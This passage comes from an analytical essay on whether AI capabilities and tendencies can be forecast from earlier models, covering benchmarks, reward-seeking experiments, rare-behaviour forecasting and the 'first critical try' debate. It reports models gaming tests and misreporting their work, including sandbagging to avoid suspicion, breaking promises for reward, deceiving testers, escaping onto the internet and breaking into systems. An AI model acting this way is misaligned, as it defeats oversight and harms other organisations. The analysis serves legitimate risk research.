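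But nobody could have predicted the timing from those two successes. If "several hundred" means 300, they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. More importantly, a rate for a single model gives no trend to extrapolate, and methods such as PassUntil need several comparable models. Anthropic had written in March that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was true of Opus 4.6, but within a month it was a poor description of what Anthropic's models could do.

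There was also very little time to act. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview widely within the company from 24 February. The next model already existed when the public read about the two exploits.

Measuring partial progress gave a better signal. No model before Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, so its all-or-nothing score showed no trend to extrapolate. But Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview then completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Someone tracking the number of steps completed could have expected a complete attack soon, but could not have known whether the last four steps would take one more model or several.

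Anthropic's other warning came from the training run, where early signs suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. So it found out about the model's abilities in time to withhold it from the public, mainly by studying the model itself. It also admits that it discovered oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate those abilities.

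### After April

In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the faster trend would continue, but the scores since then suggest that it did. AECI rose roughly 14 points a year from June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, to February 2026, when Opus 4.6 scored about 152.5. At that rate, it would have reached about 163 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 179.4, about 16 points higher. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have recalibrated the index in between, but a 16-point error is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch AI's scale.

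METR investigated the acceleration with unusual access to Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

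In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026), who redrew the chart, thinks the scores fit one large jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one.

METR's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's April account. Human researchers could have produced the jump to Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview could then have helped them build its successors faster. This combination would be worse for forecasters, because those who extrapolate a trend over time assume that the inputs to progress keep growing at their usual rate, and a model that speeds up research changes that rate.

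### Harder tests, and work outside them

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

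Tasks are easier to reward in training when a program can check success, and they are also convenient to use in benchmarks. Benchmarks may therefore be measuring the kind of work at which RL has helped most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes them badly misleading about real work. He compares time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's.

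The gap is even wider if the comparison uses the best model from any company. For 1 September 2026, Naam gets an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours from the index, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the models completed tasks of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively, with that reliability. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that is right, the benchmark figures have the wrong growth rate too, so rescaling them won't correct them.

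Some of the gap could come from how the comparison was made. Naam's method converts one index into another, and he has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which could matter more than it seems. The earlier model has a 50 per cent horizon of 5 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 75 minutes. If 15 per cent of tasks at every length are impossible, for instance because the necessary data don't exist, the model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Its measured 80 per cent horizon then drops from 75 minutes to about 19, although its ability hasn't changed. If more than 20 per cent are impossible, it can't reach 80 per cent at any task length.

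Such effects are unlikely to explain everything, because other tests point the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models tried on tasks from Epoch AI's own work all fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two top-scoring models on ECI.

How much this should reassure a developer depends on the danger. Automating AI research and designing a new biological weapon both take judgment about which questions are worth pursuing. Experts who tested Mythos Preview on biology found that it over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling which were feasible. For threats like these, a benchmark trend may well predict that the danger will arrive earlier than it does. Exploit writing is different because a computer can check whether an exploit worked, and an attacker who can try again doesn't need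 80 per cent reliability. Benchmarks for exploit writing are much closer to the harm, although they still leave out some obstacles. The Firefox test removed the sandbox, and nobody was defending the simulated company network.

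## Whether a model's tendencies carry over to its successor

The ability to write exploits, which set Claude Mythos Preview apart, does no damage until someone or something uses it. Often that would be a criminal who asks a model for help. But a model working as an agent might also break into a system when nobody had asked it to, and how often that happens depends on its tendencies as well as its skill:

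expected incidents = opportunities × chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose a model carries out 10 million tasks in which breaking into a system would help. It tries once in a million tasks and succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, so the developer can expect 0.1 break-ins. If the next model tries equally often but succeeds half the time, the expected number rises to 5. If it is also ten times less inclined to try, the number is 0.5, still five times that of the first model. Forecasts of capability cover only the success rate, not the number of tasks or how often the model tries.

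Pretraining loss is a poor guide to how likely a model is to attempt something harmful. A network learns to predict text by both honest and dishonest writers, so one with a lower loss can write a more convincing scam letter and also a more convincing fraud warning from a bank. Later training largely determines which of these the finished model tends to produce, as with the two versions of GPT-4 that differed in their safety training. A change in training can also strengthen or weaken a tendency, whereas developers try only to increase capability.

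### Tendencies across model size

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for trends in the tendencies of base models. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations of training compute. They then measured how much probability each model gave to the risky answers in 154 sets of questions from Anthropic. They sorted the questions into five groups: self-improvement, influence, self-replication, scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction).

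Risky answers in the first three groups became more likely as compute grew. For the other two groups, the table shows how many percentage points the probability changed with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

To compare the groups, the team fitted a power law to the ratio of the losses on two sets of answers:

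loss on group A / loss on group B = γ·C^δ

C is training compute, γ is the ratio's starting level, and δ describes how the ratio changes with scale. If δ is 0.01, the ratio grows by 2.3 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, and by about 10 per cent after four such increases. On all three collections, scheming and incorrigibility became less likely relative to self-improvement.

This is mildly reassuring about pretraining. However, the largest of these models used about a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and none had post-training. A base model may also give a risky answer a high probability only because it has learned that such a sentence is plausible, which is different from acting on it. Held and colleagues conclude that some additional pressure would be needed for the adversarial tendencies to emerge.

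Trends in models' tendencies can also reverse as models grow. *CRiskEval* (2024), a Chinese benchmark whose answer options carry different levels of risk, compared five sizes of the Qwen1.5 model. The tendency to choose risky answers generally fell and then rose with model size. As with inverse scaling, a forecast based only on the smallest models would have got the direction wrong. Five models are too few to show where such reversals usually occur.

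### Better at earning the reward

Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for the additional pressure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used it to train small agents on simulated problems, such as traffic control, with rewards that only roughly matched the real goal. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real goal, and some changed abruptly from serving the goal to exploiting the reward.

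In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. A larger network learned to stop cars from joining a motorway so that traffic already on it could keep moving fast. For example, with 20 cars on the motorway and 5 waiting to join, the average speed is 70 kilometres an hour if all 25 drive at 70, but 80 if the 5 stay stopped and the other 20 drive at 100. A network too weak to discover this strategy would appear to behave well, so its record would not help predict the problem in a stronger one.

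Language models raise a subtler version of the problem. A model that tries to please the grader, the program that scores its attempts in RL, behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader:

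1. Pick a harmless choice, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code.
2. Generate thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers double ones.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

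If R₁ is the rate in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. For example, rates of 80 and 40 per cent give a gap of about 1.8. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a different authority. The method generally identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of the four tests.

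The researchers then studied four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew during the run, while the gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was large on two of the four tests they analysed most closely, but smaller and mixed on the other two.

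Another test measured honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The first two columns of figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
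| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A developer who tested only models that expected a reward for honesty would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24 to 9 per cent and could have taken this for progress. The other column shows that the late checkpoint was much more willing to break its promise if it expected a reward for doing so. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

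These checkpoints came from a single run, and safety training might have changed the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. Differences in the models or their RL could explain this, but it is still a reason not to assume that every RL run increases reward-seeking.

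The size of the effect can also vary between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that others had trained to cheat on coding tasks and found more reward-seeking in both. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Someone who had measured the first model could have predicted the direction of the change in the second, but not its size.

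### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains a tendency by how common it is before training and how strongly training selects for the behaviour it produces. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues try to measure this selection with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

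A simpler invented example shows how this could happen. In each training environment, a model can earn reward either with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader wants, which works everywhere. At the start, the trick is 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. The full training run multiplies the general strategy's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With n environments, each trick gets 1/n of the practice, so its weight is multiplied by e^(10/n).

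| Number of environments | Share of attempts that use reward-seeking after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 89% |

The example assumes that tricks never transfer to other environments and that reward-seeking works equally well in all of them. It also leaves out an important alternative, doing what the developers intend. This works in many environments too, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, and adding environments may add more of these mistakes.

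Whether a model's tendencies improve or worsen also depends on what the developer rewards. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction). Scores improved on most of the more than 50 alignment benchmarks used. So a developer can't predict the next model's tendencies without knowing which training environments it will use and how reliable their graders are. Premise 5, that behaviour carries over, therefore depends partly on premise 4, that the developer makes the next model in the same way.

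### Surprises in successive models

Earlier models had cheated on Anthropic's AI research tests, so some cheating by Mythos Preview was predictable, but its two new methods were not. A filter built to catch known tricks may miss a new one, which would lead the developer to underestimate how often the model cheats and overestimate how well it does the task.

A model may also hide what it has done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about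 the secret tests.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI hasn't said what scores it expected, but it would hardly have planned a release if it had foreseen this result. Evidently it could not predict the problem from its experience with earlier models, and found it only by testing the new one. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

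Successors can also behave better. In Kaplan's preliminary audit of four Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored lower for misaligned behaviour. We can't combine these cases into a rate, because companies don't publish comparable results for every model, and a shelved model attracts more attention than one that behaved as expected.

### From a thousand queries to a million

Even for a single finished model, a developer may need to know about behaviour too rare to appear in tests. Kazdan's method forecasts the result of many attempts at the same problem, while *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts what happens when users send many different queries.

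They start by estimating, for every test query, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Let p(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Among the most dangerous queries, it approximately follows

−log p(n) = K·n^(−c)

where K and c are positive constants. OpenAI's law for GPT-4's pass rate had the same form, with training compute in place of the number of queries. Jones's team fits its law to the ten most dangerous test queries. The approach rests on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, which gives reasons to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

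In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous query has a probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth most dangerous has one in a million. The logarithm therefore shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n, which gives this forecast:

| Number of queries, n | −log p(n) | p(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
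| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

So a model that would almost certainly pass the test if it answered each query once could still show a serious weakness when a million people use it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce a harmful output. For specific harmful outputs, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

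Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, describes another test in which models could choose power-seeking and other misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods. The approach therefore covers tendencies as well as misuse, although choosing an action in a quiz falls far short of carrying it out.

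### Rare kinds of query

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries users will send. Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that appears once in a hundred million queries and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, but ten billion real queries would contain about a hundred. If these prompts work differently from ordinary ones, evaluators may learn nothing about them from the scores on ordinary prompts.

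The test of the forecasts used eleven pretrained models and 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Each forecast used 44 prompts and was repeated 200 times with different random selections. For every model, the forecast was too low at some number of queries. The table shows the factor by which it was too low at the number of queries where it was furthest off, taking the median over the repetitions.

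| Qwen3 model | Factor | Gemma 3 model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8 | 270 million parameters | 55 |
| 1.7 billion | 46 | 1 billion | 5 |
| 4 billion | 26 | 4 billion | 34 |
| 8 billion | 26 | 12 billion | 160 |
| 14 billion | 28 | 27 billion | 246 |
| 32 billion | 19 | | |

These are worst cases from a small sample of prompts, whereas Jones's team used at least 100. Each model's figure may also come from a different number of queries, so the table isn't a precise ranking. But the errors do not shrink steadily as the models grow. A developer that had tested only the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model might have multiplied its forecasts by five to be safe. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the corrected forecast would still have been about 49 times too low at the worst number of queries.

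Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make such forecasts more accurate. In a game where a small model had to guard a password, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. But training for predictability alone can make the model riskier. When they removed the restriction that discouraged this and kept the same prompts in the test set throughout, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on frontier models.

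### More queries, or a new model

These forecasts extrapolate to more queries of the same model, so they do not predict how the next model will behave. Extreme value theory can help with additional queries because they come from a distribution that the developer has already sampled. A scaling step gives every query a new probability, so the next model has its own constants K and c, and the theory does not relate them to the old ones.

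Suppose the next model matches the one in the invented example at n = 100, with a p(n) of one in a million, but has a c of 0.25 instead of about 0.18. At 100,000 queries, its p(n) is 8.6 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent, and at a million it is 25 per cent instead of 6.5 per cent. A short test could fail to distinguish the two models, and a perfect forecast for the first would underestimate the second's p(n) at these larger values of n by a factor of about four to five.

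The method is most useful between training and release, when the developer can estimate K and c for the new model and decide whether to release it to millions of users. By then, the developer has already decided to train the model and may have begun using it internally. To forecast a whole scaling step, it would have to measure the constants in a series of models and show that they change predictably. The results from the eleven models aren't encouraging, though they measure forecast errors, not the constants themselves. Each model would also have to respond to test queries as it does to real ones, but the late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

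## Whether safe steps are evidence about the first dangerous one

All of developers' experience so far comes from models that could not have overpowered humanity. Some researchers think this experience, extended one model at a time, is the best available guide to the first model that could. Others expect it to be a poor guide at that step.

### Learning from the current system

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) makes the case for learning step by step. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company planned to release increasingly powerful systems and gain experience with each, to minimise situations in which developers have only "one shot to get it right". It also said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

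Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained how this plan depends on a view of AI progress. The company had once expected AGI to arrive at a single, discontinuous moment. If AGI arrives that way, developers can practise for it only by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

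OpenAI qualifies this conclusion, calling lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". In 2023 it also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the early ones were slow, because AI might speed up its own development. Fortune (2025) reported a different objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who thought the company was tipping towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, a run of safe models becomes an argument for releasing the next one.

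Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, also expects gradual change but is much less optimistic about the outcome. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that already changes it a great deal. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning, or "fire alarm", beforehand.

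According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Christiano recently put the chance of a slow takeoff, in his sense, at only 40 per cent. A fast takeoff could still consist of many small steps from one model to the next if developers took them in quick succession, but they would have less time to learn from each step.

### The first critical try

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*. He argues that developers must get alignment (getting an AI to pursue what they intend) right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. One of his examples is an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepts that developers can collect all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but says that once the systems are powerful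 enough, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

In a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn", his colleague Nate Soares described how good behaviour might fail at this point. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some stage begin to carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics, biotechnology and psychology. He expects the good behaviour its developers trained into it to carry over less far, because that behaviour depended on conditions that no longer hold.

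Both writers compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for a long time people's desires served that end fairly well, until they invented contraception. Yudkowsky says the break came late and quickly, so someone who watched the first 40,000 years of a 50,000-year rise would have seen little sign of it. This is one case, and natural selection differs in many ways from a developer who can inspect, test and retrain a model. But it shows that a long record of apparent success can end without a gradual decline.

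In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to escape or win, and developers can test their ideas on it. After the gap, those ideas must already work. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

The argument combines three claims, each with a different reply: dangerous conditions differ in kind from safe ones, a model's options change once it could succeed at doing harm, and people can correct failures below the threshold of danger but not above it.

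### Safe and dangerous conditions

Developers can't train a model by scoring actions that would kill the people doing the scoring. Yudkowsky concludes that all training for good behaviour has to happen where bad behaviour is harmless, and that its effects have to carry over to conditions where bad behaviour is dangerous. Some problems may not appear in the safer conditions, and others may appear, go away after a first fix and return in a stronger model. He expects many of these problems to appear at about the same time if ability rises sharply.

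*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* answers that developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and so on, so the methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Many differences in degree, each small enough to handle, may add up to a difference in kind between the first model and the last. The post adds that the sharp gain Yudkowsky predicted had not yet happened, although developers were already using AI heavily in AI research.

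Small steps help only if people notice what goes wrong at each one. Suppose a method for keeping models well behaved has a 98 per cent chance of continuing to work at each of 20 steps. If every failure goes unnoticed, the chance that the method still works at the end is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If developers notice and repair nine failures in ten, the chance rises to 0.998²⁰, or about 96 per cent, with the same number and size of steps.

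Developers do notice some failures. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing it, and shelved the model. But a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that this becomes harder when a model has an incentive to get round its developers' defences, because each step then makes the model more capable before the developers have adapted. Another commenter says that Anthropic's methods for detecting misaligned aims rely heavily on its models being unable to hide them. If that is right, the rate of repair in the example would fall as the models improve, possibly without anyone noticing.

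### Options that appear only with power

Someone who wants to rob a bank but knows the guards would stop them behaves like any other customer. Yudkowsky expects the same of an AI that would prefer to be rid of its operators. It has good reason to behave well while an attempt to remove them would fail, and it seriously considers trying only once it expects to succeed. If so, we should expect good behaviour below that point from well-aligned and badly aligned models alike.

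One of the problems he expects from very capable AI is that it will deliberately look more aligned than it is, to deceive its developers. If we know nothing else, he argues, we might guess that about half of the other problems will appear before this one and half after. That second half would then first appear when models had already begun to deceive their testers. The guess is arbitrary, as he more or less admits, but the point doesn't depend on the exact share.

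An OpenAI researcher writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that current models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. The researcher adds that further experiments "will tell us almost nothing new" about how models would behave without human constraints.

One reply is that waiting for the right moment takes skill. A model has to judge its own chances, resist acting early and leave no trace of its intentions, and moderately capable models will probably get some of this wrong. A model might also have reason not to wait, because its developers may soon replace it with a model that has different aims.

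The incidents of summer 2026 fit this reply. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, in July, began to break into other companies' systems. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These models were nowhere near able to win a conflict with humanity, yet they misbehaved in ways that people eventually discovered. So misaligned behaviour does not always stay hidden until it is fatal. The incidents are weaker evidence against the claim that some misaligned behaviour stays hidden until then, because a model that hid its behaviour more carefully would not have appeared in the record.

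Developers can also stage the dangerous situation in advance, by giving a model a fake chance to escape or seize control and seeing whether the model takes it. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only as far as developers foresee which problems will appear later, produce them early, and find solutions that still work when the danger is real. He doubts that training against bad behaviour in a toy version of the situation would fix much beyond the specific cases trained on. This is a prediction about future models, so tests on current ones can't directly confirm or refute it.

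### Failures that nobody can correct

Yudkowsky does not consider alignment impossible. He writes that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas were any good. He argues that they won't get those retries, because a failure above the threshold would leave nobody to learn from it.

Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can still learn a good deal beforehand. They can study small versions of alignment failures, try out methods and measure how well they understand a model's inner workings. He thinks the lack of retries makes the problem much harder for institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve it before continuing, but has a smaller effect on the science.

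Yudkowsky also says that weaker systems provide information, but the two disagree about how much of it will still apply above the threshold. Engineers have succeeded at first critical tries before, as when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt after years of tests on the ground and in orbit. Those engineers had a good theory of gravity, engines and orbits, so they knew which test results would carry over and what they still had to check. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model's aims change as it grows, and the scaling laws described earlier predict its loss rather than its aims.

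*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, concludes that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. MIRI also objects that OpenAI treats experience with released systems as if it were the only meaningful evidence about alignment. Christiano's examples are mostly of other kinds of evidence, so one can reject OpenAI's reliance on released systems and still expect to learn from weak models.

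People also may not correct a failure even when they can. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). OpenAI's plan relies on learning from failures in this way. But Yudkowsky and his co-authors point out that the agents began to break loose in May, that OpenAI publicly described the incidents only at the end of July, and that the public learned in August how much worse they had been. During those months, most people outside the company had no chance to learn from the incidents.

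### Ten good steps and one miss

Bayes' theorem shows how much a run of safe steps should change someone's mind. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. In the smooth world, a new model stays within its developer's forecast 99 per cent of the time. In the jumpy world, it does so 90 per cent of the time. Every step multiplies the odds in favour of the jumpy world by the ratio of the two probabilities:

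new odds = old odds × (0.90/0.99) if the step stays within forecast

new odds = old odds × (0.10/0.01) if it misses

Someone who starts with even odds and sees ten good steps, then one miss, would reason as follows.

| Evidence so far | Probability of the jumpy world | Chance that the next step misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.5% |
| Ten good steps | 28% | 3.5% |
| Ten good steps and one miss | 79% | 8.1% |

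Each good step is evidence against the jumpy world, but only weak evidence, because most steps are good in both worlds. A single miss cancels out about 24 good steps. It would take 31 good steps in a row to bring the probability of the jumpy world below 5 per cent, and a developer takes only a few large steps a year.

The calculation assumes that each step is an independent trial with the same chance of being dangerous. Real steps vary in size and method, so ten steps of more pretraining are weak evidence about the first step of heavy RL. Successive models also often share data, staff and even a base model, so ten good results may amount to only three or four independent ones.

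Someone also has to decide what counts as a miss, usually without a forecast registered in advance. Analysts disagreed by several months about how far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of its trend. In the example, the probability of the jumpy world is 26 per cent if the eleventh step counts as within forecast and 79 per cent if it counts as a miss. The record is also selective in either world, because nobody can look back on a step that killed everyone.

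Yudkowsky's argument goes further than these corrections by describing a third world, in which models below the threshold of danger stay within forecast 99 per cent of the time, but the first model above it goes badly wrong half the time. Safe steps are just as likely in this threshold world as in the smooth one, so no number of them changes the odds between the two. If the two worlds start out equally likely, the chance that the first dangerous model goes wrong remains 25.5 per cent (half of 1 per cent plus half of 50 per cent). Someone who began by giving the threshold world a 5 per cent chance would also have no reason to raise that figure. Much of the disagreement about safe steps is therefore about which odds to start with, and observing safe steps can't resolve it.

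Staged tests can shift these odds to the extent that models believe the tests are real. Suppose that in the threshold world a model misbehaves half the time when it believes it could win, and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. In the smooth world it always misbehaves 1 per cent of the time. If the model believes one in five of the staged opportunities is real, ten clean and independent results lower the probability of the threshold world from 50 to 26 per cent. If it believes only one in fifty is real, they lower it to 48 per cent. Models are getting better at recognising tests, so a developer could run the same tests every year, get the same clean results and learn less from them each time.

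### Safety rules that rely on earlier models

Developers and regulators have written rules that rely on inferring one model's risks from the previous model. Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to set its warning tests so that a model would trigger them while its effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level.

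The margin of six is larger than the interval of four so that a model that narrowly passes one test is tested again before it reaches the dangerous level. If that level is 600 units, the warning comes at 100. A model that passes at 99 is tested again at 396, still about a third below the dangerous level. The scheme works if dangerous ability rises steadily with effective compute and the tests detect it. It gives no protection against an ability that appears abruptly between 99 and 396 and is dangerous from the start. It also requires the developer to know roughly where the dangerous level lies, which the forecasting methods described earlier can rarely establish.

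The October 2024 version used the interval to decide which models needed a full assessment. Anthropic would first check whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant a fourfold gain in effective compute on tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. A model that met neither condition didn't need its own full assessment, so Anthropic in effect relied on the earlier model's result.

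In 2025, Anthropic tried a different format, a written argument about risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on misaligned aims to be "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. This is a direct inference from current models to later ones, and it is useful that Anthropic stated its limit.

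The policy's third version added risk reports. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this version gave up Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The new version also replaced a fixed rule about compute with judgement about each set of models. Judgement can take account of a new training method, which a multiple of compute may miss, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has complied with the policy.

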